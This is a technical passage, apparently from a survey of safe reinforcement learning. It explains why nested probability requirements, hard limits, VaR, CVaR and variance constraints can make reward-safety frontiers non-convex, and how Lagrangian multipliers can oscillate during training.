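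CPCTL is needed because some nested formulas have no equivalent without nesting, which Ohlmann and colleagues state as a theorem. The two delivery robots illustrate why. If the robots' accidents happen at the same step, both produce the same sequences of "safe" and "unsafe" labels with the same probabilities. A formula without nesting depends only on those probabilities, so it cannot distinguish the robots, but the nested requirement with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6 does.

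The algorithm adds counters and yes-or-no marks to each state. Each probability statement in the formula has a counter between 0 and 1, which is a lower bound on the probability that the condition inside the statement holds from that state. Every statement, including the probability statements, has a mark for whether the state satisfies it. A probability statement can be marked "yes" only if its counter is at least the statement's threshold. When the policy picks an action, it also sets the counters and marks for each possible next state.

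For a requirement of the form "always Φ₁", the counter follows two rules:

- if the current state does not satisfy Φ₁, the counter is 0;
- otherwise, it is the average of the counters in the next states, weighted by their probabilities.

In the example with state s, the inner counter tracks the probability of having no accident, and the outer counter tracks the nested score.

| State | Inner counter | Outer counter |
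|---|---|---|
| Safe end | 1 | 1 |
| Accident | 0 | 0 |
| s, with q = 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Start, with q = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| s, with q = 0.9 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Start, with q = 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.5 |

The first rule causes the jump. When q rises above 0.8, the inner counter at s falls just below 0.6, and the outer counter drops from 0.6 to 0. Ordinary avoidance needs only averaging, which never produces such a drop.

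Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if the counters and marks obey such rules at every state the policy can reach, they are all correct. A planner can therefore check a requirement about endless runs one step at a time.

Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state. This version stores a set of combinations of counters, because a policy with a better outer counter may have a worse inner one. It works as follows:

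1. For each state, find the conditions that some policy can satisfy with certainty by keeping to the right labels forever. Set their counters to 1 and the others to 0.
2. For each state, consider every way of randomising over the actions and every choice of one stored combination for each next state. Calculate the resulting counters with the rules above.
3. Discard combinations that are no better than another on any counter and worse on at least one.
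4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the starting state has a combination that meets all the outer thresholds.

In step 2, the policy assigns a single combination to each next state. It cannot toss a coin to choose between two combinations for the same state, because that would require a recorded coin, and the original model has nowhere to store the result.

### What the algorithm guarantees

The algorithm is sound, meaning that for every combination it stores, some policy does at least as well on every counter. That policy uses the counters as its memory and updates them after each step. A planner can therefore stop the algorithm after any number of rounds and use what it has found so far.

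Completeness, the guarantee that the algorithm finds a suitable policy if there is one, requires assuming that some policy would still meet the requirement if every threshold, inner and outer, were raised slightly. Ohlmann and colleagues call this a generalised Slater's assumption, after a condition in optimisation that some solution must satisfy the constraints with room to spare. Under this assumption, the algorithm finds a policy after finitely many rounds. Part of the proof replaces an arbitrary policy with one that has finite memory. This may slightly lower the probabilities, but the spare room keeps them from falling below the original thresholds.

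Nested requirements need the spare room because a small error in the inner probability can have a large effect on the outer result. Suppose the true inner probability at a state is exactly 0.6, and successive rounds give lower bounds of 0.59, 0.599, 0.5999 and so on. For an ordinary requirement, these bounds would soon be close enough for most purposes. But if a nested requirement has an inner threshold of 0.6, every bound falls below it, and the outer counter stays at 0 however many rounds the algorithm runs.

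With thresholds of p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the example with state s satisfies the assumption, since q = 0.4 gives a nested score of 0.9 and a safety of 0.8 at s. Also requiring a reward of 4 would force q = 0.8, which leaves no room. An outer threshold of 1 always violates the assumption, because no probability can exceed 1. If no policy meets the requirement, the loop as written never stops, so the algorithm can confirm that a requirement is achievable but not that it is unachievable.

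### When the safest policy scores worse

A natural shortcut would be to minimise the risk of an accident and hope that this also maximises the nested score. Ohlmann and colleagues give a counterexample in which both thresholds are 7/12, or about 0.583. The agent makes a single choice at the start:

- The first action leads to a state from which half of the runs are safe forever. The other half enter a second state, where the chance of an accident is 1/2.
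- The second action leads to a state where the chance of an accident is 1/3.

The first action has a safety of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the second. But half of its runs pass through a state with a safety of only 1/2, which is below the inner threshold, so its nested score is 1/2. After the second action, the agent is in a state with a safety of 2/3, which qualifies. Only the runs with an accident fail, and the nested score is 2/3. The safest policy therefore fails the requirement, while the other meets it. (The text of the paper names s₅ and s₇ as the unsafe states, but the probabilities in its diagram fit only if the unsafe states are s₄ and s₈.)

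This example has a trade-off but no gap. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, its safety is 2/3 + x/12 and its nested score is 2/3 − x/6, so the achievable points form a straight line. The two actions lead to different states, so the state records which action the agent took, just as it could record the result of a coin flip.

Ohlmann and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two grids in which a robot must avoid the unsafe outer edges. The ground gets more slippery towards the left edge, and the robot may slide in any available direction. On the right, the ground is moderately and uniformly slippery. The inner condition is that, with probability at least 0.6, the robot avoids the edges until it reaches the goal at the top, or forever. The algorithm maximises the probability of staying in states that meet this condition.

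The first grid has 7 × 7 squares and a central wall with a corridor on each side. The best policy takes the agent through the right-hand corridor and keeps it in the fifth column where possible. As in the small counterexample, this policy has a higher overall risk of reaching an unsafe edge than one that uses the left-hand corridor, but a lower probability of entering a high-risk square.

The second grid has 9 × 10 squares and a hole in the wall. Under the best policy, the robot follows the right side of the wall, in the sixth column, and heads back towards that column when it slides away. If the robot ends up too far left and the wall blocks its way, it follows the left side of the wall, in the fourth column.

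### Two reasons for steps in a plot

Ohlmann and colleagues plot the achievable combinations of the outer and inner probabilities at the starting square of each grid. Both curves have steps, but neither shows a trade-off between reward and safety, because the algorithm searches for a policy that meets the requirement and does not maximise a separate reward. To plot reward against the nested score, a planner would have to store expected reward along with the counters.

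A plot can have steps because the frontier itself has them, or because the planner has computed only some of the frontier's points and hasn't connected them. The example with state s can show both. Suppose a planner tries only q = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and plots the best reward found for each required score.

| Required score rises above | Best reward found drops | With q in steps of 0.05 | True frontier |
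|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | From 5 to 4 | From 5 to 4 | From 5 to 4 |
| 0.8 | From 4 to 3 | From 4 to 3.75 | No drop |
| 0.85 | From 3 to 2 | From 3 to 2.75 | No drop |
| 0.9 | From 2 to 1 | From 2 to 1.75 | No drop |
| 0.95 | From 1 to 0 | From 1 to 0.75 | No drop |

All five drops look the same in the first plot. When the planner tries more values of q, the last four shrink and the curve approaches a slope, but the first drop keeps its full height.

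Ohlmann and colleagues explain in a caption that their curves are step functions because convexity is not guaranteed, and that they left the points unjoined to keep the results sound. Each curve is therefore a certified lower bound, meaning that a policy exists for every point on or below it and better policies may exist above it. In the same caption, they call the second grid's curve an example of a non-convex frontier, but they do not prove this, and the proofs in their appendix cover the algorithm's correctness rather than the frontier's shape. The rule that sets a counter to 0 makes a real gap in the frontier plausible. But lower bounds alone cannot confirm one, since another round of the algorithm might find a policy inside it, and the completeness theorem does not give the number of rounds needed.

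D'Argenio and colleagues could use lotteries to join the points on their frontier. In the example with state s, however, the line from (0.8, 4) to (0.5, 5) includes points that no policy achieves unless the state records the result of a coin flip.

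## How do hard limits and tail-risk measures change the shape?

Hard limits and tail-risk measures, like nested probabilities, can make the Pareto frontier non-convex even when the planner can randomise freely. This is usually because choosing at random between two policies does not give the average of their scores on these measures.

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a battery and chooses one of three rounds for the day.

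| Round | Energy used | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 4 | 5 |
| Long | 4 with probability 0.8, 8 with probability 0.2 | 9 |

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual ways to impose a limit B on the total cost of a run, which here is the energy used:

- an expectation constraint requires the average total cost to be at most B;
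- a chance constraint requires the probability that the total cost exceeds B to be at most δ;
- an almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within B with probability 1.

Each has an anytime version, which applies to the running total after every step, not just the last. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies the strictest of these, called simply an anytime constraint, under which no possible run exceeds the budget at any point. The anytime version makes a difference only when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, because otherwise the running total is highest at the end. Suppose a car with a tank of 5 units plans to use 6, take on 4 and use 3 more. The final total is 5, which satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but the car would run dry before reaching the pump.

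The table gives the robot's best reward under each type of constraint, with lotteries allowed.

| Energy limit B | Average within B | Above B on at most 10% of days | Never above B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5.14 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The values in the average-energy column rise in a straight line until the robot can take the long round every day, while those in the other two columns rise in steps.

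### Varying the probability or varying the limit

A chance constraint involves two numbers, B and δ, and the frontier's shape depends on which of them the owner varies. If B stays at 5, only the long round can exceed it, and a lottery between the medium and long rounds gives

V(δ) = 5 + 20δ, for δ from 0 to 0.2.

This frontier is convex for the same reason as the accident frontier, since the probability of exceeding a fixed limit is also an expected value.

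With δ fixed at 0.1, the best reward is 3.6 when the limit B is at least 2 but below 4, 7 when it is at least 4 but below 8, and 9 from 8 upward. A policy's value at risk (VaR) at the 90% level is the lowest limit it exceeds with probability at most 0.1. The plot of best reward against VaR is therefore a staircase here, even with lotteries.

VaR also doesn't depend on how bad the worst outcomes are, an objection raised in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014). A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the medium and long rounds uses 8 units on one day in ten, and its VaR is 4. If it used 80 units on those days, its VaR would still be 4.

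### Why a lottery cannot soften a hard limit

Under an almost-sure or anytime constraint, every policy the lottery might draw must stay within the limit. The lottery's reward is an average over those policies, so at least one of them earns at least as much as the lottery. For example, an even lottery between the medium and long rounds earns 7 but still needs a limit of 8, and the long round alone earns 9 at that limit.

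McMahan and Zhu prove this for policies that randomise at any step. The planner goes through the policy one decision at a time. Wherever the policy might take several actions, the planner keeps only the one with the highest expected future reward. Every run that can still occur was possible under the original policy, so none exceeds the budget, and the expected reward does not fall. Randomisation therefore cannot raise the best achievable expected reward under a hard limit, so allowing it does not remove the steps in the frontier.

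In a model with finitely many states, actions, possible costs and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies. The best reward can change only when the limit equals one of their worst-case costs, so the frontier is a staircase (or flat, if a single policy is best at every feasible limit). If the robot could choose its speed on a continuous scale, the best reward might rise smoothly with the limit. The frontier might even be convex without lotteries, if each extra unit of energy gained less reward than the one before.

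The optimal policy usually needs to remember the total cost so far, and nothing else beyond the current state and time step. Suppose the robot's first delivery uses 0 or 1 unit of energy with equal probability, and the robot then chooses whether to make a second delivery, which uses 1 unit and earns 10. The limit is 1 unit in total. A policy that ignores how much energy the robot has used must always skip the second delivery and earns 0, while a policy that keeps track can make it half the time and earns 5 on average. McMahan and Zhu show that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps.

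McMahan and Zhu prove that enforcing a hard limit by solving the easier expected-cost problem with a smaller budget can also lose an arbitrary amount of reward. If each of the three risky jobs causes exactly its stated damage, a hard budget of 5 allows a reward of 22 and an expected budget of 5 allows 24. But the policy that earns 24 causes 6 units of damage in two runs out of three. To keep every run within 5, the planner would have to cut the expected budget to 3, where the reward is 16.

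### What makes these limits hard to compute

McMahan and Zhu turn an anytime-constrained problem into an ordinary MDP by adding the running cost to the state:

1. Start with a running cost of 0.
2. For each state and running cost reached so far, allow only the actions that cannot push the total above the budget, whatever cost they turn out to have.
3. Record the new states and running costs that those actions can lead to, and repeat until the last step.
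4. Solve the resulting MDP for reward alone, ruling out any path that could lead to a state with no allowed action.

The amount of computation depends on how many different cost totals can arise. If costs are non-negative whole numbers and the budget is 100, at most 101 totals are within budget. With 40 optional jobs whose costs have many decimal places, there could be more than a trillion.

This growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs and rewards, because the knapsack problem is a special case of it. Randomising avoids this difficulty under an expected budget, but not under a hard one. With two or more hard budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

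Planning under a chance constraint is also NP-hard, even though the frontier is convex. If the state includes the cost accumulated so far, the planner can treat the probability of exceeding the limit as an expected cost and use linear programming, but the program may have exponentially many variables.

### Approximating a staircase

An approximation can err in cost or in reward, and the difference matters near a step. McMahan and Zhu round the running costs down, which leaves fewer totals to consider. The resulting policy earns at least V(B), but its cost may reach B + ε. To stay within B, the planner can run the same method with a budget of B − ε, but this guarantees a reward of only V(B − ε). For the battery robot with a limit of 8 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed reward falls from V(8) = 9 to V(7.9) = 5.

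McMahan and Zhu ran experiments on random problems with one state and two actions. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximate method handled 100 steps in about two seconds, with at most 10% overspending. The version that may overspend and the version that may not earned similar rewards even in the worst trials, so a slightly smaller budget reduced the reward only a little in these problems.

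In the 2024 paper on deterministic policies, McMahan finds the lowest-cost policy that reaches each target level of reward, then picks the highest target whose policy stays within the cost limit. Because the method rounds rewards instead of costs, the policy satisfies the limit exactly and earns within ε of the best deterministic reward. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε, as long as the largest reward is not too large. The method handles a single expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint, but not chance constraints, for which finding even one permitted policy is NP-hard.

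In the 2025 paper, McMahan relaxes chance constraints slightly and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a policy whose reward is within ε of the optimum and whose cost exceeds B + ε with probability at most δ + ε. According to the paper, this was the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints. The method can also combine different kinds of constraint, but only if the number of constraints is fixed. If that number grows with the size of the problem, finding even a policy that nearly meets them all can be NP-hard.

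### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share of the probability, such as 10%. If several outcomes tie at the edge of that share, only enough of their probability counts to fill it. For the robot that uses 8 units on one day in ten, CVaR over the worst 10% is 8. If it used 80 units on those days, CVaR would be 80, but VaR would not change.

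CVaR lies between the ordinary mean and the worst possible outcome. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that it equals the mean when the share is 100% and the worst outcome when the share is 0.

Suppose policy one always has a cost and reward of 0, and policy two always has a cost and reward of 10. The owner measures CVaR over the worst 10% of runs.

| Probability of drawing policy two | Expected reward | Average of the two CVaRs | CVaR of the lottery |
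|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a lottery draws policy two with probability 0.1, the worst 10% of runs all cost 10. Its CVaR is therefore as high as policy two's, but its reward is only 1. As the CVaR limit rises from 0 towards 10, the best reward rises slowly from 0 towards 1. At a limit of 10, the best reward jumps to 10, because the owner can then use policy two every time.

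If the measure covered the worst 50% of outcomes instead of the worst 10%, the reward would climb to 5 before the jump. At 100%, it would climb to 10 in a straight line, which is the frontier for expected cost. As the share shrinks towards 0, the slope flattens and the frontier approaches the staircase for a hard limit.

A standard formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev explains the gap. For a random cost Z and a worst share β,

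CVaR(Z) = minimum over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / β }.

For any fixed threshold t, the expression in braces is an expected value, so its value for a lottery is the weighted average of its values for the two policies. But the best t is 0 for policy one and 10 for policy two, and the formula applies a single t to the whole lottery. The lottery's CVaR can therefore be higher than the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs, but never lower. The region on and below the frontier is a union of convex pieces, one for each t. In this example, t = 0 gives the slow climb and t = 10 gives the jump.

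This is consistent with finance writers often calling CVaR a convex measure, because they are describing a portfolio, where an investor holds part of each asset. An owner who could split one day's work equally between the two policies would have a certain cost of 5 and a CVaR of 5, whereas tossing a coin between them gives a cost of 10 half the time and a CVaR of 10.

CVaR does not always break convexity. Suppose an accident on any of the three delivery routes costs 1 unit. Over the worst 10% of trips, CVaR is ten times the accident probability, or 0.1 for route A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. No lottery between the routes has an accident probability above 0.1, so its CVaR is the average of the routes' CVaRs, weighted by how often each route is chosen, and the frontier is a straight line from A to C. Over the worst 5%, however, B and C both have a CVaR of 1, because at least 5% of trips on each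 route have accidents. The best reward then rises from 2 at a limit of 0.2 towards 5.56 as the limit approaches 1, and jumps to 10 at 1.

### Planning with CVaR

Many papers on CVaR in MDPs set no separate safety limit and instead maximise the CVaR of the reward itself, meaning the average reward in the worst share of runs. Randomising does not help with this task. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) explains why this is so when the number of steps is fixed. Once the planner fixes a threshold, it only has to minimise the expected amount by which the reward falls below it, and a deterministic policy can do so if the state also tracks how far the run is from the threshold. The planner then chooses the best threshold.

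*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy generally depends on the history. Whether a run ends up among the worst tenth depends partly on the reward it has earned so far.

With a separate reward and a CVaR limit on cost, randomising can help again. At a limit of 5 in the example above, the best deterministic choice earns 0 and the best lottery earns 0.5. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, study problems of this kind with simultaneous constraints on CVaR, VaR and expected value. They bound the difficulty of these problems and describe how much memory and randomisation the policies need.

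For long-run performance, the planner can instead take the CVaR of the reward at each step and average it over time. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a stationary randomised policy can maximise this measure, even among policies that use the whole history. The policy doesn't need to track the total reward so far, because the measure treats each step separately. For the same reason, the measure doesn't capture the risk of many small losses adding up over a run.

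CVaR of a total can be very hard to compute when runs have no fixed length. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that deciding whether the best CVaR of an accumulated total passes a given threshold is at least as hard as the Positivity problem. The Positivity problem is to decide whether every term of a sequence is non-negative when each term is a fixed linear combination of earlier ones. Mathematicians do not know whether any algorithm can always solve it.

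Recent work has focused on practical methods. When a learner uses only the worst 10% of its simulated runs, discarding the rest is one cause of slow learning, according to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) addresses a related weakness in earlier dynamic programming methods, which gave the planner very little information until late in the run. It spreads that information over the steps without changing the problem, and proves that the resulting value iteration and Q-learning methods converge. Its experiments cover only models small enough for their values to fit in a table.

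For VaR, *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) alternates between computing the VaR of the current policy's reward and solving an ordinary MDP to find a policy less likely to fall short of that level. It proves that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy. Total reward over a fixed number of steps again requires extending the state.

### Variance

An owner who wants predictable results might limit the variance of the total reward or cost. If a lottery draws policy 1 with probability p and policy 2 otherwise, its variance is

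pv₁ + (1 − p)v₂ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)²,

where v₁ and v₂ are the policies' variances and m₁ and m₂ are their means. The last term is the variance that the draw itself adds. For instance, sure costs of 0 and 10 both have a variance of 0, but an even lottery between them has a variance of 25. The example also shows a weakness of variance as a safety measure, since it rates a certain cost of 10 as highly as a certain cost of 0.

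The extra term can produce a jump much like the one for CVaR. Suppose a cautious action always gives a reward of 0, and a bold one gives 8 or 12 with equal probability, so its mean is 10 and its variance is 4. Choosing the bold action with probability 0.04 also gives a variance of 4, but a mean reward of only 0.4. As the variance limit rises from 0 towards 4, the best mean reward therefore rises only towards 0.4, then jumps to 10 when the limit reaches 4.

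*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example in which the frontier curves inward without a jump. The reward from one action has a mean and variance of 0, and the reward from the other has a mean and variance of 1. If the variance limit is 1/2, a deterministic policy can only take the first action, which earns 0. A policy that takes the second action with probability 0.29 meets the limit and earns 0.29 on average, whereas the straight line between the two actions would give 0.5 at the same variance.

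The non-convexity comes from how variance is calculated. The expected total reward and the expected square of that total are both expected values, so the pairs that policies can achieve form a convex polygon. Variance is the second value minus the square of the first, and subtracting that square can make the set of achievable mean-variance pairs non-convex.

Under a variance limit, a planner may even turn down reward. In another example from the paper, the first step gives 0 or 1 at random, and the agent can then take another 1 or decline it. If the variance must be 0, the agent declines after receiving 1 and accepts after receiving 0, so its total is always 1. This is the best result the limit allows, although always accepting would give a total of 1 or 2.

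Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that even deciding whether some policy has zero variance is NP-hard. In their proof, half of all runs end at once with a total reward of 0. The others pass through a series of states, each with its own number, which the agent must either add to or subtract from the total. The variance is 0 only if the signed numbers always sum to 0, so the agent has to split them into two groups with equal sums, which is known to be NP-hard.

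Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an approximation method that divides the possible mean rewards into narrow bands and uses linear programming in each band to find the smallest expected square of the total reward. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps and in the size of the rewards. The answer may be slightly off in both mean and variance, and they know of no efficient way to approximate the smallest variance at an exact mean. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the lack of an efficient approach to accumulated rewards as a gap in the field.

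### Safety measures compared

In the table, the planner may use any lottery over history-dependent policies, and reward is an expected value. "Not in general" means that lotteries make the frontier convex in some models but not in others.

| Safety measure | Do lotteries make the frontier convex? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Yes | A lottery has the average cost of its parts |
| Highest expected running cost at any step | Yes | A lottery's highest value is at most the average of its parts' highest values |
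| Probability of never meeting an unsafe state | Yes | Each run counts as 1 or 0 |
| Probability of exceeding a fixed cost limit | Yes | Each run counts as 1 or 0 |
| Cost limit that every run must respect | Not in general; a staircase when total costs take discrete values | The worst policy in the lottery sets the limit |
| VaR, the cost limit that runs exceed with at most a fixed probability | Not in general | A lottery's VaR can be higher than the average of its parts |
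| CVaR of cost | Not in general | A few costly runs can fill the worst share |
| Variance | Not in general | The draw adds variance when the means differ |
| Nested probability | Not in general; yes if the state records the draw | One policy's risk at a state affects whether other runs through it count |

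## What does a weighted sum or penalty miss?

A weighted sum gives each policy π the score R(π) + λS(π), where the weight λ ≥ 0 is the amount of reward that one unit of safety is worth. A penalty of λ for each accident ranks policies the same way, because R − λ(1 − S) is the same score minus the constant λ. A planner that maximises such a score cannot single out an unsupported point, such as route B.

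For the three delivery routes, C scores highest when λ is below 88.9 and A scores highest when it is above. As the owner raises the penalty, the robot therefore switches from ten accidents per hundred trips to one, and never takes route B, which has five. Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025) note in *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* that the weighted-sum method works only for convex fronts. Other scores, such as the Chebyshev score, can select B.

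### The Lagrangian and the duality gap

When the planner has a required safety d, it can write the weighted sum as a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ(S(π) − d).

The weight λ is now called a Lagrange multiplier. Subtracting λd doesn't change which policy scores highest for a given λ, but it gives the score a useful meaning. A policy that meets the limit has S(π) − d ≥ 0, so its score is at least its reward. The highest score at any λ is therefore an upper bound on V(d), the best reward that a permitted policy can earn. The dual value is the lowest of these bounds:

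D(d) = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the maximum over π of L(π, λ).

The duality gap is D(d) − V(d). For the three routes and a required safety of 0.95, the scores are:

| λ | Route A: 2 + 0.04λ | Route B: 5 | Route C: 10 − 0.05λ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 88.9 | 5.56 | 5 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 150 | 8 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 |

The bound is lowest where the scores of A and C cross, at λ = 8/0.09, or 88.9. The dual value there is 5.56 and the best single route earns 5, so the duality gap is 0.56.

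The gap is also a vertical distance on the plot of reward against safety. Points with the same Lagrangian score lie on a line with slope −λ, and the line's height at safety d equals the score. For each λ, the planner raises the line as far as it can while still touching an achievable point. It then chooses the λ whose line is lowest at d. At d = 0.95, this is the line through A and C, which passes 0.56 above B. At every threshold, the gap equals the reward lost by committing to one route. If the planner may use lotteries, V(0.95) is 5.56 and there is no gap.

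### When is the gap zero?

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero in discounted problems where the planner may use any stationary randomised policy. They assume that rewards and safety scores are bounded and that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because expected reward is not generally a concave function of a policy's action probabilities.

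The proof uses V(d) instead. V is concave, and so the frontier is convex, because the average of two occupancy measures is itself an occupancy measure. By a standard theorem, this concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero gap.

Rozada and colleagues extend the result to deterministic policies in atomless models, such as the one where the robot chooses its route from a continuous pressure reading.

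Randomisation does not close the duality gap if the safety measure itself makes the frontier non-convex. In the nested-probability example with one risky state, the best reward at a required score of 0.65 is 4, but the dual value is 4.5. The gap is larger in the CVaR example, where the best lottery at a limit of 5 earns 0.5 and the dual value is 5. A penalty on CVaR selects the costly policy when λ is below 1 and the cost-free one when λ is above 1. It never selects a lottery whose CVaR equals the limit.

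Uncertainty about the model can also cause a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the planner knows a transition probability only to within a range and must prepare for the worst case. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Why the best multiplier may not give a safe policy

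Zero gap means that the best multiplier gives the correct optimal value, but finding a policy that achieves this value within the limit is a separate problem. At λ = 88.9, route A, route C and every lottery between them have the same Lagrangian score. Only the lottery that picks C with probability 4/9 has a safety of 0.95 and a reward of 5.56. A planning algorithm that maximises the score may return any of these policies, and most standard algorithms return a deterministic one. The robot then either takes C and has twice as many accidents as the owner allows, or takes A and is safe but has a reward of only 2.

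At the multiplier's best value, the planner is indifferent between many policies, but for most of them a different multiplier would lower the Lagrangian score. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors, with the multiplier as the opponent. If the opponent chooses each move with probability 1/3, a player wins equally often with any strategy. But a player who plays rock every time will lose once the opponent adjusts.

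*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two constraints. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

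Suppose each step at the base earns 1, and each step in region 1 or region 2 earns a weight λ₁ or λ₂:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there.
- If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

The correct policy gets the highest score only in the last case, and there it ties with other policies, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common. Some deterministic policy always maximises the weighted sum, so if the constrained problem has only randomised solutions, the best multiplier must produce a tie.

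### Why learned multipliers swing

Reinforcement learning methods often adjust the multiplier during training instead of fixing it by hand, as *SafeDojo* (2026) does for robots that act on images and instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard remedy, which raises the multiplier when the policy violates the limit and lowers it when the policy has room to spare. In terms of safety, the update is

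λ ← max(0, λ + η(d − S(π))),

where η is the step size.

For the delivery robot, let d = 0.95 and η = 100, and let the multiplier start at 0. Each time the planner chooses C, the multiplier rises by 5, and each time it chooses A, the multiplier falls by 4. The planner chooses C for the first 18 steps, until the multiplier reaches 90. The multiplier then takes the values

90, 86, 91, 87, 92, 88, 93, 89, 85

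and returns to 90. The planner chooses A at the five values above 88.9 and C at the four below it. No single step gives an acceptable solution, but over the cycle the average safety is 0.95 and the average reward is 5.56. Drawing one of the nine policies at random and following it is the optimal lottery.

The average safety comes out right because the multiplier keeps a running total of the shortfalls. After K steps it is at least its starting value plus η times the sum of all the differences d − S, so

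average shortfall ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / (ηK).

In the example, the multiplier never exceeds 93, so the average shortfall after 1,000 steps is at most 93/100,000, or about 0.001, even though the first 18 steps all used C. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a similar result for long-run averages. Under their assumptions, the agent meets its limits with probability 1 and its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds the difference between the safety score at any step and the required score.

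However, the planner must average whole policies, not their action probabilities. In the workshop example, the lottery that picks "always fast" with probability 0.6 meets the limit of 0.5 workshop days, but a robot that drives fast with probability 0.6 on each depot day has 0.54 workshop days, which exceeds the limit. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not average their policies either, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store every network from training.

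Many learning methods update the policy gradually instead of solving for the best policy each time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran such a method on the monitoring example for 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each. The policy still switched between extremes, but late. The multiplier for one region passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, so the temporary violations were larger than when the agent switched immediately.

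The relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates also matters. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state and two actions, in which the best policy takes each action half the time. The policy keeps moving between the two deterministic extremes when the multiplier changes slowly and the policy quickly, but it converges, with some oscillation, when the speeds are reversed. According to the post, nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs with two speeds use the slow multiplier. Paternain and colleagues prove a convergence result for the dual value in this arrangement, which does not rule out a policy that never settles.

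### Making the final policy usable

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multiplier part of the state. During training, the agent learns a good policy for every multiplier in a range. Once deployed, it keeps updating the multiplier from its own record and acts on the current value. The multiplier serves as memory because it rises when the agent has fallen behind on a requirement and falls when the agent has caught up. This resembles the workshop robot that remembers past breakdowns, which also achieves the randomised optimum without choosing at random.

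In a test of the method, an agent in a square area had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the four requirements. The guarantee depends on a long run, in which the agent can make up for earlier shortfalls. A robot that makes only one trip has no later trip on which to make up for a risky choice.

Another solution is regularisation, which adds terms to the Lagrangian that remove the ties, so that each multiplier has one best policy. Suppose the planner for the three routes adds τ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across the routes. It then chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(L/τ). With τ = 1 and λ = 91.4, the probabilities are 0.43 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.35 for C. This policy has a safety of 0.95 and a reward of 5.43, slightly below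 the true optimum of 5.56. With τ = 0.1, the loss in reward is only about 0.001, but the choice is much more sensitive to λ. At τ = 0.01, a step size of 100 makes the multiplier swing again.

Rozada and colleagues regularise the problem by penalising large actions and the square of the multiplier. They prove last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy approaches the solution of the regularised problem without averaging. The proof assumes that the regularised value of an action is concave in the action. They cite earlier last-iterate results for randomised policies with finitely many actions.

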